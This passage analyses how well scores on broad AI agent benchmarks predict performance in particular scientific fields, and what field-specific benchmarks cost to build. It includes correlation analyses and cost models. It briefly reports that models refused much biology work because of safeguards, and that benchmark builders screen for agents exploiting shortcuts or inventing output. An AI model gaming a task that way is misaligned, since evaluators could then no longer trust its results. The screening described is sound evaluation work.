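There is also a shortcut for whole fields. Suppose that a benchmark has K fields, that the scores in each field are put on a scale with the same spread, and that every pair of fields has the same correlation r. Then Σσ² is proportional to K and Σσ⁴ to K + K(K − 1)r², which gives

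ED = K/(1 + (K − 1)r²).

With 14 subjects and an r of 0.95, the result is 1.1. Sha and Zhao report the same figure for MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, so for ranking the models they tested, the 14 subjects provide little more information than one subject would.

### One dimension by subject, nearly seven by question

Sha and Zhao got an ED of 6.8 when they calculated it from 47 models' answers to 12,257 individual MMLU-Pro questions instead of from subject scores.

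The two figures are compatible. On any one question, a model may have seen an odd fact in training, misread a table or guessed correctly. These accidents produce patterns in the question data that have nothing to do with biology or law. Each subject has about 875 questions on average, so the patterns largely disappear in the subject scores.

Pass-or-fail data also inflate ED, and correcting for this lowers it from 6.8 to about 4. Sha and Zhao treat ED as an upper limit rather than a count of separate skills. The figure by question is less certain than the figure by subject, because a later passage in the same paper puts MMLU-Pro and BBH between 20 and 27.

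A benchmark with a few tasks per field is more like the question data than the subject averages. Even if one general ability explained all the real differences between agents, five ecology tasks would measure it with a lot of noise. The case for general ability therefore supports pooling results from all fields, but it does not make a five-task field score more reliable on its own.

Sha and Zhao also found that subject labels are a poor guide to how varied tasks are. In the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, 100 tasks that used a single software library had an ED of about 18, compared with about 19 for 100 tasks spread across seven libraries. Most of the variety came from the logic of the individual tasks. If the same is true in science, two analyses in different fields may have more in common than an analysis and a field survey that are both in ecology.

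### Why question sets may be a poor guide to agents

The strongest evidence for general ability comes from models that answer questions without tools. However, an agent that knows as much ecology as chemistry could still fail more often in ecology if the software is harder to install.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that completes each step correctly 95% of the time will finish a task of 20 independent steps 36% of the time. At 90% per step, it will finish only 12% of the time. An agent that is slightly less reliable in one field than in another may therefore get similar scores in both on multiple-choice tests, but its scores could differ widely on long projects.

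A correlation between models also says little about agents if the harness can change their order, as it did in SciWorkBench.

The choice of models has an even larger effect. Across the full Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlate at about 0.5. Among 188 selected better-known models, the correlation is −0.64. Differences in model size largely explain the reversal, but the negative correlation among the 188 models remained after Sha and Zhao adjusted for size. A buyer comparing similar models could therefore find a trade-off that does not appear across the whole leaderboard.

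The best models on the leaderboard were also more varied than those just below them. Sha and Zhao ranked all 4,576 models by overall score and calculated ED, which has a maximum of 6, for successive groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 near the top. They suggest that the leading developers train their models in different ways, for example with more emphasis on reasoning or on following instructions.

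Results for agents are scarcer and mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, results from 134 agents have an ED of 7.9, compared with about 106 for random results in a table of the same size. The dominant pattern is almost identical to the agents' overall success rate. These results show a strong general ability, but only within software. AgentBench, which tests agents in several different environments, has an ED of 2.2 out of a possible 5, though part of that variety is probably noise because the data cover only 25 models.

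### Leaders with uneven strengths

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A model m has a capability C, and a benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

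1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Epoch scales its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Such an index is built on the assumption that one number can describe a model, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

Epoch AI's indices for separate domains are a better test. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, they keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculate models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in one domain, such as mathematics. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model that scores 160 overall.

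Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these values for the two leading models of September 2026:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Someone who chose a programming agent by the overall index would have picked the model that is weaker at programming. On a hypothetical software benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, the three-point gap translates into predicted scores of 60% for GPT-6 Astra and 67% for Fable 5.1.

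These deviations are small compared with the pace of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart and came out about a year apart, so GPT-6 Astra's four extra points in mathematics equal two or three months of progress. The domain indices can also be noisy, since a model needs results on only two benchmarks in a domain to be given an index for it.

But the pattern in software engineering has recurred over too many years and releases to be random error. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models have scored above their overall index in software engineering in most generations. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, because Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their overall index there.

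GDPx, a newer benchmark, shows a similar split. It has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including biology, materials science and chip design, or about 19 per domain. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but describe Astra as bad at software engineering.

Agents can also be better at some kinds of work than at others. On a test of long office projects by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on analytical quality but worse on presentation.

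Mathematics and software engineering are at best related to laboratory science, so these results are only indirect evidence about chemistry and ecology. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its benchmark, SDE, ties questions to 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Scores varied so much between scenarios that the best model changed from one research project to another. However, the leading models also shared many weaknesses, which is consistent with their having similar abilities. When models are similar in ability, chance will also change their ranking on small samples of questions.

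### Rankings by breadth and by depth

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) tested whether models that know a little about many subjects also know a lot about one. Its software asks a model a question at the level of an encyclopedia summary, picks a concept from the answer and asks something more specialized about it. The questions can go as far as recent research.

There are 30 questions at each level. If A(i) is the share of correct answers at level i, the share of lines of questioning that survive to level d is

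S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d).

The model's depth score is the sum of its survival rates, S(d), over all levels, and testing stops once S(d) falls below 20%. A model that answers 80%, 50% and 50% correctly at the first three levels has survival rates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and a depth score of 1.4.

Five unnamed commercial models took the test in four subjects:

| | Medicine | Constitutional law | Ancient Rome | Quantum computing | Average |
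|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.55 | 6.49 | 4.96 | 5.33 | 6.08 |
| Model B | 5.41 | 4.16 | 5.36 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| Model C | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 6.06 | 5.31 |
| Model D | 4.85 | 6.94 | 5.24 | 6.21 | 5.81 |
| Model E | 3.52 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 3.45 | 3.67 |

Model A leads Model D by 2.70 in medicine but trails it by 0.88 in quantum computing. Sheppert estimates a standard error of about 0.3 for Model A's score in medicine. If the other scores are equally precise, a swing this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps, such as Model B's lead of 0.12 in Roman history, could easily be due to chance.

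The average correlation between the models' rankings in two subjects is 0.42, but it falls to −0.17 without Model E, which is last in every subject. A test in any of the four subjects would have identified the weakest model but would not have helped much in ranking the others.

Sheppert's comparison of breadth and depth covers only four of the models. They ranked A, B, C, D on MMLU and A, D, C, B by average depth, a rank correlation of 0.2. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even perfect agreement would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The result could mean that breadth and depth are separate abilities, or that they are the same ability measured badly.

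The models did not all face the same questions either, because each model's answers determined its follow-up questions. A model that mentions only familiar concepts may get easier ones. Sheppert sees this as a merit, since such a model is staying within what it knows, but the different questions make the scores harder to compare.

### NatureBench: twelve agents in six areas

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for this question because it tests agents on scientific problems in several fields. Its 90 tasks come from papers in six Nature-family journals. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method, and tries to match or beat the published result. In one task, it uses a gene network to predict which genes are involved in cancer.

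The agent has four hours, usually one graphics processor, and no web search. It can submit answers repeatedly and see their scores. A language model then reviews the run and disqualifies shortcuts such as invented output. Scores are relative to the published result, as in AGENT4SCI. An agent matches a paper if it does at least as well and surpasses it if it does more than 10% better.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, matched 47.8% of the papers and surpassed 17.8%. These models are several generations old, but the pattern of their results is still informative.

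Wang and colleagues ranked the six areas by how often agents matched the papers. Relational reasoning, which involves networks and graphs, was the easiest at 60.0%, and biomedical modeling was the hardest at 17.9%. The order was roughly the same for each of the ten agents in this analysis, with correlations to the combined ranking between 0.71 and 1.00.

It would be easy to read those figures as evidence of general ability, but they compare areas, not agents. A made-up example shows the difference:

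| | Cell biology | Molecular design |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 80% | 30% |
| Agent Y | 75% | 35% |
| Agent Z | 70% | 40% |

All three agents do worse in molecular design than in cell biology, but the best agent in cell biology is the worst in molecular design, and the correlation between the two rankings of agents is −1. Anyone choosing an agent needs this correlation, which comes from comparing the agents within each field rather than comparing each agent's results across fields.

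The published table of results by area is detailed enough to calculate how far agents' rankings in one area predict their rankings in another. These are the Spearman correlations between the twelve agents' rankings in each pair of areas, based on how many papers they matched. The number of tasks is in brackets.

| | Protein biology (16) | Cellular omics (31) | Physical modeling (13) | Molecular design (11) | Relational reasoning (5) |
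|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular omics (31) | 0.74 | | | | |
| Physical modeling (13) | 0.69 | 0.75 | | | |
| Molecular design (11) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.41 | | |
| Relational reasoning (5) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | |
| Biomedical modeling (14) | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

All 15 correlations are positive, and their average is 0.45, far below the 0.95 for MMLU-Pro's subjects. Without the weakest agent, MiniMax-M2.7, the average falls to 0.31.

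The five relational reasoning tasks are too few to rank the agents. Ten of the twelve agents matched exactly three papers, so every correlation between relational reasoning and another field depends on the other two agents. Biomedical modeling has more tasks but is hardly more informative, because the agents matched between one and five of its 14 papers, a spread no wider than one would expect by chance from twelve equally good agents.

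### Whether noise explains the low correlations

Noise lowers correlations, so a correlation of 0.45 doesn't prove that the agents have different strengths. One way to check is to work out what the table would look like if the agents differed only in general ability.

The agents' overall scores have a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points if each task were an independent draw with a pass rate of one third. Variances add, so the standard deviation of true ability is √(9.3² − 5²), or about 8 points.

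An average area has 15 tasks, and the standard error of an area score is then about 12 points. The share of the variance that reflects real ability is

7.9²/(7.9² + 12²) ≈ 0.3.

When two scores measure the same ability and each has this much noise, their expected correlation is also about 0.3. The calculation probably overstates the noise, because some papers are hard for every agent and so do not affect the ranking. If this shared difficulty accounts for half of the task-to-task variation in results, the expected correlation rises to about 0.5.

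The actual average of 0.45 falls within that range. The NatureBench results are therefore about what one would see if agents had no special strengths. They are also compatible with moderate special strengths, since twelve agents are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Each area would need between about 135 and 320 tasks for noise to make up only a tenth of the variance in area scores.

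The agents' methods may also have made the areas look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues found that 45.5% of successes came from turning the scientific problem into an ordinary prediction problem and training a model on it. Only 8.3% came from a different method that the agent chose by reasoning about the science. As in AGENT4SCI, every task is to improve a method, so an agent that is good at machine learning has an advantage in all six areas. Correlations could be lower for designing fieldwork or interpreting odd results.

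The overall ranking was a fairly good guide to which model to use in each area. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first overall and was best or tied for best in five of the six areas. The exception was biomedical modeling, where GPT-5.5 matched five papers and Opus 4.7 matched three. A laboratory that used Opus 4.7 for everything would have lost little, and possibly nothing, since a difference of two papers could easily be due to chance.

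General results are therefore a reasonable starting point when nothing better is available. They are useful for ruling out agents like MiniMax-M2.7, which was last or tied for last in five areas. They are much weaker evidence about which of two leading agents is better in a given field.

### Agents made for one field

Performance in one field is hardest to predict from performance in another when models are specialized. For example, if twelve general-purpose agents finish in the same order in biology and chemistry, and a thirteenth, trained for biology, comes first in biology and seventh in chemistry, the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.88. But someone choosing a biology agent by its chemistry results would rank the best candidate seventh.

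An average correlation can thus be high even when the prediction fails for the agent that matters. Specialists are usually a small part of the population, so they have little effect on a statistic such as ED. In BigCodeBench, general programming ability was the main pattern and accounted for 16.5% of the variation. The next pattern accounted for 3.8%, but it distinguished models made for programming from general-purpose ones in 94% of pairs.

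In the life sciences, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind was the best model on LifeSciBench at its release, about ten points ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5.5. A drug company that had looked only at general-purpose rankings would have missed it.

General-purpose models may have caught up within a few months. This assumes that OpenAI's September figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are average rubric scores and that the two versions of the benchmark are comparable. Special training and general progress can both raise results in a field, so a buyer who knows only that a model is a specialist can't tell whether it is currently ahead of general-purpose models.

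Safeguards can make a capable model score badly in one field because it refuses the work, as Claude Fable 5.1 did with most of LifeSciBench. Testing a model in physics would not reveal that it refuses to plan an experiment with a virus. In GDPx, Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked first in biology but sixth overall, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more often. The leaderboard changed when they left out the three domains where safeguards sometimes intervene and gave partial credit.

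A handful of biology tasks is enough to detect a model that refuses most of them, but it would not have revealed a specialist's advantage such as GPT-Rosalind's ten-point lead. LifeSciBench has 750 tasks, but none are in physics or geology, so it cannot show whether GPT-Rosalind is worse than GPT-5.5 in those fields.

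## What it costs to build, check and run enough tasks

If results from other fields are a poor guide to the best agent for ecology, writing more ecology tasks would help, but the fourth premise is that this is expensive. At plausible prices, a benchmark of 200 tasks costs between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, whether the tasks come from one field or from twenty. A benchmark with enough tasks to detect ten-point differences within each of the twenty fields would cost about $22 million. Most of the money pays for expert time, and about half of the total is spent on tasks that reviewers reject.

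### The parts of the cost

Suppose that a benchmark has N tasks in K fields. Its cost in the first year is roughly

C = KS + N(1 + q)((w + v)/a + h) + NMkr.

The letters stand for:

- S: setting up one field, which means installing its software, obtaining its data and finding experts
- w: writing one candidate task and making it run
- v: having experts review one candidate
- a: the share of candidates that survive review
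- h: human baselines, in which an expert does some of the tasks for comparison, averaged over all tasks
- q: the share of tasks that builders replace during the year because they have become too easy
- M, k and r: the number of agents, the trials per task and the cost of one trial

Dividing by the acceptance rate, a, adds the cost of rejected candidates to the cost of each accepted task. If one candidate in five is accepted, builders pay for five candidates to get one task.

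Only the first term, KS, depends on the number of fields. Everything else grows with the number of tasks.

### Expert time

Published figures on expert time are patchy and often come from benchmarks outside science. *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests agents on Earth systems and natural hazards, is one of the more informative sources. Its six doctoral-level experts and twenty undergraduates spent an average of more than 50 hours each on review, or over 1,300 hours in total. The experts set the scientific questions and approved the scoring, while the undergraduates checked sources and repeated calculations.

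Tasks based on real research are also limited to problems that scientists have already spent time on. The projects behind the tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026) took about 270 days each on average, though benchmark builders do not pay for that time.

Turning a research problem into a task takes programming as well as scientific knowledge. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional computer work, an expert describes a workflow and an engineer turns it into a task an agent can run. If the engineer finds a gap in the logic, the task goes back to the expert.

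Human baselines are cheap for short tasks. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office work, experts did 96 tasks they had not seen before. They took 1.37 hours per task, or about 130 hours in total, and the exercise revealed minor problems in 10% of the tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that a human baseline for 110 web tasks would cost $4,950, assuming three hours per task at $15 an hour.

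Those figures are of little use for long scientific tasks. If a task takes a specialist a month at $100 an hour, one human attempt costs about $16,000. That probably helps explain why some of the hardest benchmarks, including Into the Unknown, have no human results for comparison.

### From 920 proposals to 70 tasks

Most candidates for Terminal-Bench-Science did not make it into the first release.

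| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 920 | – |
| Approved proposals | 464 | 50% |
| Tasks built and submitted | 386 | 83% |
| Accepted tasks | 70 | 18% |

The first filter takes little work because a proposal is only a description. According to Snorkel AI, a language model checks that the proposal is feasible and complete, then two human reviewers judge whether it is realistic and clear and whether its instructions give away too much or too little.

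Contributors then build the approved tasks. They had submitted finished tasks for 386 of the 464 approved ideas.

Rejecting a task at the last filter wastes the most work, because contributors have already built it. Automated checks look at the task's structure and grading code. Reviewers then check that the reference solution passes, that leading agents do not solve the task easily, and that an agent told to cheat does not find a shortcut. One expert checks the science, another the construction, and a final reviewer the overall quality. Terminal-Bench attributes the low acceptance rate to the difficulty of finding tasks that are scientifically interesting, hard for agents and precise enough to grade.

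Contributors built about 5.5 tasks for each one accepted. Some of the 316 tasks not yet accepted may appear in later releases, so the acceptance rate could rise above 18%.

This kind of review also catches problems that are hard to spot just by reading a task. *FrontierPhysics* requires contributors to run leading agents on each task at least three times, and an expert in a closely related field reads the records of those runs. Common faults include ambiguous instructions and numerical tolerances so tight that a correct physical model fails.

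### From 5,500 papers to 90 tasks

NatureGym, the automated system behind NatureBench, starts with published papers instead of proposals. A language-model agent runs every stage, and people confirm the critical corrections.

| Stage | Papers or tasks left | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from ten journals | about 5,500 | – |
| Article type | about 2,500 | News, editorials, corrections and reviews |
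| Suitability | about 200 | Papers without a gradable machine-learning problem and public data |
| Data | about 180 | Papers whose files turn out to be incomplete or unusable |
| Construction | about 160 | Papers that cannot be turned into a working task |
| Trial runs | 90 | Tasks with faults that appear only when an agent attempts them |

The suitability filter removes 92% of the research articles. It has three requirements:

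- **The task:** the paper's main contribution has to be a machine-learning method or problem. This excludes laboratory experiments, pure theory and hardware.
- **The grading:** the paper has to claim the best result so far on a measure of quality that a program can calculate without human judgment.
- **The data:** all of the data must be public, complete and no larger than 50 gigabytes.

Many of the rejected papers are presumably excellent science. As in AGENT4SCI, the filter mainly determines what kind of work the benchmark covers.

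About 160 tasks reached the last stage after passing the system's own checks, 36 of them automated. The builders had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt every task, which exposed leaked answers, missing data and distorted problem descriptions. In a second round, two agents received the original papers and tried to reproduce the methods. After human review, the builders dropped another 45 tasks for systematic defects and made small repairs to 17.

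The trial runs eliminated about 44% of the tasks that had passed the automated checks. At least one of the two agents reproduced the published result in only 35 of the final 90 tasks. *NatureBench* attributes the remaining failures to limited computing resources and the agents' weaknesses.

### What happened when reviewers had five minutes

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions, not an agent benchmark, but it is a well-documented example of errors getting past a quick review.

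Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) spent three to five minutes on each question. They did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take longer than five minutes. Question writers had to show that leading models got the answer wrong.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own AI tools, it estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

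One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

Phan and colleagues then ran their own checks and revised their paper. They found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

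*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later correction, went further. It confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain, often because the experts could not agree or lacked the necessary specialty. Since "uncertain" means only that the reviewers could not settle the matter, these counts do not show that 73% of the original answers were false. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

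These repairs took far more work than the original reviews. Experts screened each question, and several models attempted it eight times. Two independent teams then proposed corrections to the faulty questions, and a third group made the final decision.

Keeping only questions that models failed probably made errors more common. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the remaining 190 are kept. All 50 faulty questions are kept too, because a correct response never matches the official answer. The error rate therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the final set (50 of 240). Any benchmark that selects tasks because agents fail them has the same problem, and careful review becomes more important as agents improve.

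### Errors in benchmarks for scientific agents

An agent task has more parts than an exam question, and they all have to be consistent with each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for contradictions between these parts.

Twelve defects were found in ScienceAgentBench, the 102-task benchmark by Chen and colleagues, even though nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks before release. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions named one heart-signal file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions required drugs to be listed as chemical codes, but the grading program checked for their names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

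BixBench, FutureHouse's biology benchmark, had similar problems, even though independent reviewers had checked it before publication. Independent experts re-examined 50 of its tasks and changed the question, the answer or both in 17. That share is comparable to the share of tasks with errors that FutureHouse found in someone else's benchmark.

Faults in the software around a task can matter as much as faults in the task itself. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) examined records of agents' runs on three benchmarks, two of them scientific. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a missing file, a crashed browser or a software package it could not load. Some of those agents might have failed even without the obstacle.

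Checking tasks for contradictions is becoming much cheaper. Tu and colleagues audited the 50 BixBench tasks with five models for less than $15 in total, or under 30 cents per task. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 separate issues that experts had corrected, and they flagged other possible faults. Such an audit is worth running, but an expert still has to decide which of the other faults are real, and that is the most expensive part of review.

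### The cost of running agents

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of about $1.84 each. Before they built shared software to run the benchmarks, setting up a single one could take a person-week.

The average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The evaluators skipped one model on Online Mind2Web because they expected the test to cost about $20,000. They also had to discard the results of a set of runs they had paid for, after discovering that one harness contained examples from the test.

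Newer scientific tasks cost more to run. On Terminal-Bench-Science, testing one agent costs from $383 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $14,180 for Claude Fable 5. Each agent makes 210 attempts, so an attempt costs between about $2 and $68. Testing all 17 agents on Snorkel AI's leaderboard cost about $64,000, or $18 per attempt on average. This is ten times Kapoor and colleagues' average, although the models and prices also differ.

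Agents that cost more to run do not always score higher. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on that leaderboard and cost $4,997, about a third as much as Fable 5. On *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a set of 146 tasks in which agents operate scientific software on screen, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 22.6% at $0.23 per task, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 26.3% at about $3.60.

Model fees are sometimes only part of the cost. All but three of NatureBench's 90 tasks use a graphics processor. If each of its twelve agents attempted every task once and ran to the four-hour limit, the benchmark could take almost 4,200 hours of graphics processor time.

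### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A task that every agent passes still costs money to run but no longer helps show which agent is better. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best score reached 75% within about three months. The leading agent now fails the equivalent of about 18 of the 70 tasks, so a better agent can beat its score by at most that many.

Builders now often replace a whole benchmark, as the general Terminal-Bench series shows. The best score on version 2.1 had reached 83.8% by early June 2026. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) introduced a harder version in July. By October, Snorkel AI was also listing results for version 4.0, with a top score of 64.8%.

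Domain-specific benchmarks also become too easy for newer models. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 98% on CompBioBench, a set of 100 computational biology tasks from April 2026. The model came out in September, so after five months the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement. Benchmarks with very long tasks may stay useful for longer, since the best score on BixBench3 has risen only about four points since August.

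Replacing tasks creates a further expense, because scores from different versions are not comparable unless someone retests the old agents. Terminal-Bench keeps a version number for each task, so testers can rerun only new or changed tasks. This reduces the cost of running the benchmark but not the cost of writing replacement tasks.

### Two hundred tasks in one field or twenty

To combine these costs, suppose expert time costs $100 an hour. Suppose also that setting up a field takes 100 hours, writing a candidate task takes ten and reviewing it takes two. We assume one candidate in five is accepted, which is close to the rate for submitted tasks at Terminal-Bench-Science. To provide a human baseline, a second expert does a fifth of the tasks, at ten hours each.

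The builders test ten agents three times on each task, at $18 per trial, and replace a quarter of the tasks during the year. The hours, hourly rate and replacement rate are assumptions, while the survival rate and the cost per trial come from Terminal-Bench-Science.

An accepted task then costs ($1,000 + $200)/0.2 = $6,000, plus an average of $200 for the baseline. The table gives the totals in thousands of dollars.

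| | 200 tasks in one field | 200 tasks in 20 fields | 2,600 tasks in 20 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up fields | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Writing accepted tasks | 200 | 200 | 2,600 |
| Writing rejected tasks | 800 | 800 | 10,400 |
| Expert review | 200 | 200 | 2,600 |
| Human baselines | 40 | 40 | 520 |
| Running ten agents | 108 | 108 | 1,404 |
| Replacing easy tasks | 310 | 310 | 4,030 |
| **Total** | **1,668** | **1,858** | **21,754** |
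| Tasks per field | 200 | 10 | 130 |
| Smallest difference detectable in a field | 8 points | 36 points | 10 points |

The last row uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for Terminal-Bench-Science, including a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents.

Spreading 200 tasks over twenty fields adds only 11% to the cost, but each field's score becomes too imprecise to tell similar agents apart. Restoring that precision in every field makes the benchmark about twelve times as expensive.

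The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If builders kept half of the candidate tasks instead of a fifth, the 2,600-task benchmark would cost about $10 million. If they had to replace every task within the year, 200 tasks in one field would cost $2.6 million instead of $1.7 million. Volunteers could reduce the spending but not the amount of work.

At these prices, running more trials can improve precision for less money than adding tasks. With 200 tasks, raising the number of trials per task from three to ten improves precision about as much as adding 42 tasks, and would cost about $250,000 instead of about $350,000. But even unlimited trials could improve precision no more than adding a third more tasks.

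A total of $22 million is a lot for a university group, but a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing could easily afford it. Building twenty separate benchmarks of 130 tasks would cost the same in total, or about $1.1 million each. The main financial advantage of domain-specific benchmarks is therefore that different groups can split the cost, each paying for the field it cares about.

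### Whether AI can write the tasks

The strongest challenge to the fourth premise is that experts may no longer need to write the tasks. *AutoSciBench* describes a system in which AI agents write them, and tests it in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging.

The system starts with questions from an existing benchmark in each field and methods from published papers. An agent chooses a topic, a type of data and the analysis the task should require. It then plans the task, obtains or simulates the data, calculates the answer and writes the question. The answer must be unique and in a fixed format so that a program can check it for an exact match.

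The model then tries to solve the task three times. The same model, acting as a judge, reads the attempts and decides whether the task has a clear answer and how hard it is. A task counts as hard if all three attempts fail. If the task is unclear or too easy, the system revises it, for up to ten rounds in total. It also applies lessons from each task to the next.

In one task, the agent must count molecules from sequencing data. Scientists attach a short tag to each molecule before copying it, so they can count the originals later. In the first version of the task, counting the different tags gave the right answer. The system then added realistic reading errors, which made copies of one molecule appear to have different tags. In all three attempts, the agent counted the errors as extra molecules.

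Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write 50 tasks per field. The cost per task ranged from $22 to $114, or about $1,100 to $5,700 for 50 tasks. The tasks were also harder than existing ones. Ten models averaged 79.8% on the human-written biology benchmark, 57.4% on Opus 4.8's tasks and 74.1% on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The same two models rated each task from 1 to 5 for clarity of the answer, usefulness and suitability for testing agents. On average, they rated the AI-written tasks higher than the human-written ones in all three fields, although in materials science they rated the human-written tasks higher for having a clear, checkable answer. But the models were partly judging their own work, and they saw only the question and data, so their ratings cannot show whether the official answers are correct.

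Keeping tasks because every attempt at them fails also risks keeping wrong answers, as happened in Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, matched 96% of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had written in both biology and materials science. Unless it repeated GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes, at most 4% of those answers are wrong. For Opus 4.8's tasks, the best agent matched 81% of the answers in biology, 83% in imaging and 90% in materials science, so a larger share could be wrong.

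Those high scores also mean the new tasks are already becoming too easy. Claude Opus 5 scored 19.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote. But at these prices, builders could afford to replace all the tasks every few months.

Using AI to write tasks could therefore make a benchmark much cheaper. If each task costs $100 to generate and takes an expert two hours to check, and half of the tasks pass, the 2,600-task benchmark would cost about $4.2 million instead of $22 million, with the other assumptions unchanged. Running the agents would account for a third of the $4.2 million.

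The savings apply only to work that suits this method. Every AutoSciBench task is an analysis of data files with one exact answer, and NatureGym excludes papers without a score that a program can calculate. An ecologist could use such a system to generate hundreds of tasks on estimating population sizes, but judging an agent's plan for a field survey would still take the ecologist's time, because several different plans could be good.

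Another limitation is that an automated system that starts from existing benchmarks may have the least to build on in fields with few tasks, which need new ones most. Biology and materials science already have plenty of human-written tasks to learn from, but Terminal-Bench-Science has only one task each in ecology, ocean science and climate.

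## How broad and domain-specific results can be combined

Terminal-Bench-Science has one ecology task, so an ecologist comparing agents has three trials per agent from ecology and 207 from other sciences. A standard statistical method can combine the few ecology trials with a prediction based on the others. It also shows how much broad and domain-specific results improve each other, which allows a more exact test of the argument's conclusion that people need both kinds of benchmark.

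### The weight a field score deserves

Suppose an agent's overall score, adjusted for the difficulty of ecology tasks, predicts a pass rate of P in ecology. The agent's true ecology pass rate differs from P by its field deviation, and field deviations have standard deviation τ. The agent also attempts n ecology tasks and scores Y. If a single task result has variance σ², the sampling error of Y has variance σ²/n.

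A combined estimate gives the field score a weight of w and the prediction the rest:

wY + (1 − w)P.

Its error comes partly from the sampling error in Y and partly from the field deviation that P misses. If the two are independent, the expected squared error is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to w is zero, which means wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ². Solving for w gives

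w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

For pass-or-fail tasks with a pass rate near 50%, σ is 50 points. The table gives w for three possible values of τ.

| Tasks in the field (n) | τ = 3 points | τ = 8 points | τ = 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks needed for w = ½ | 278 | 39 | 11 |

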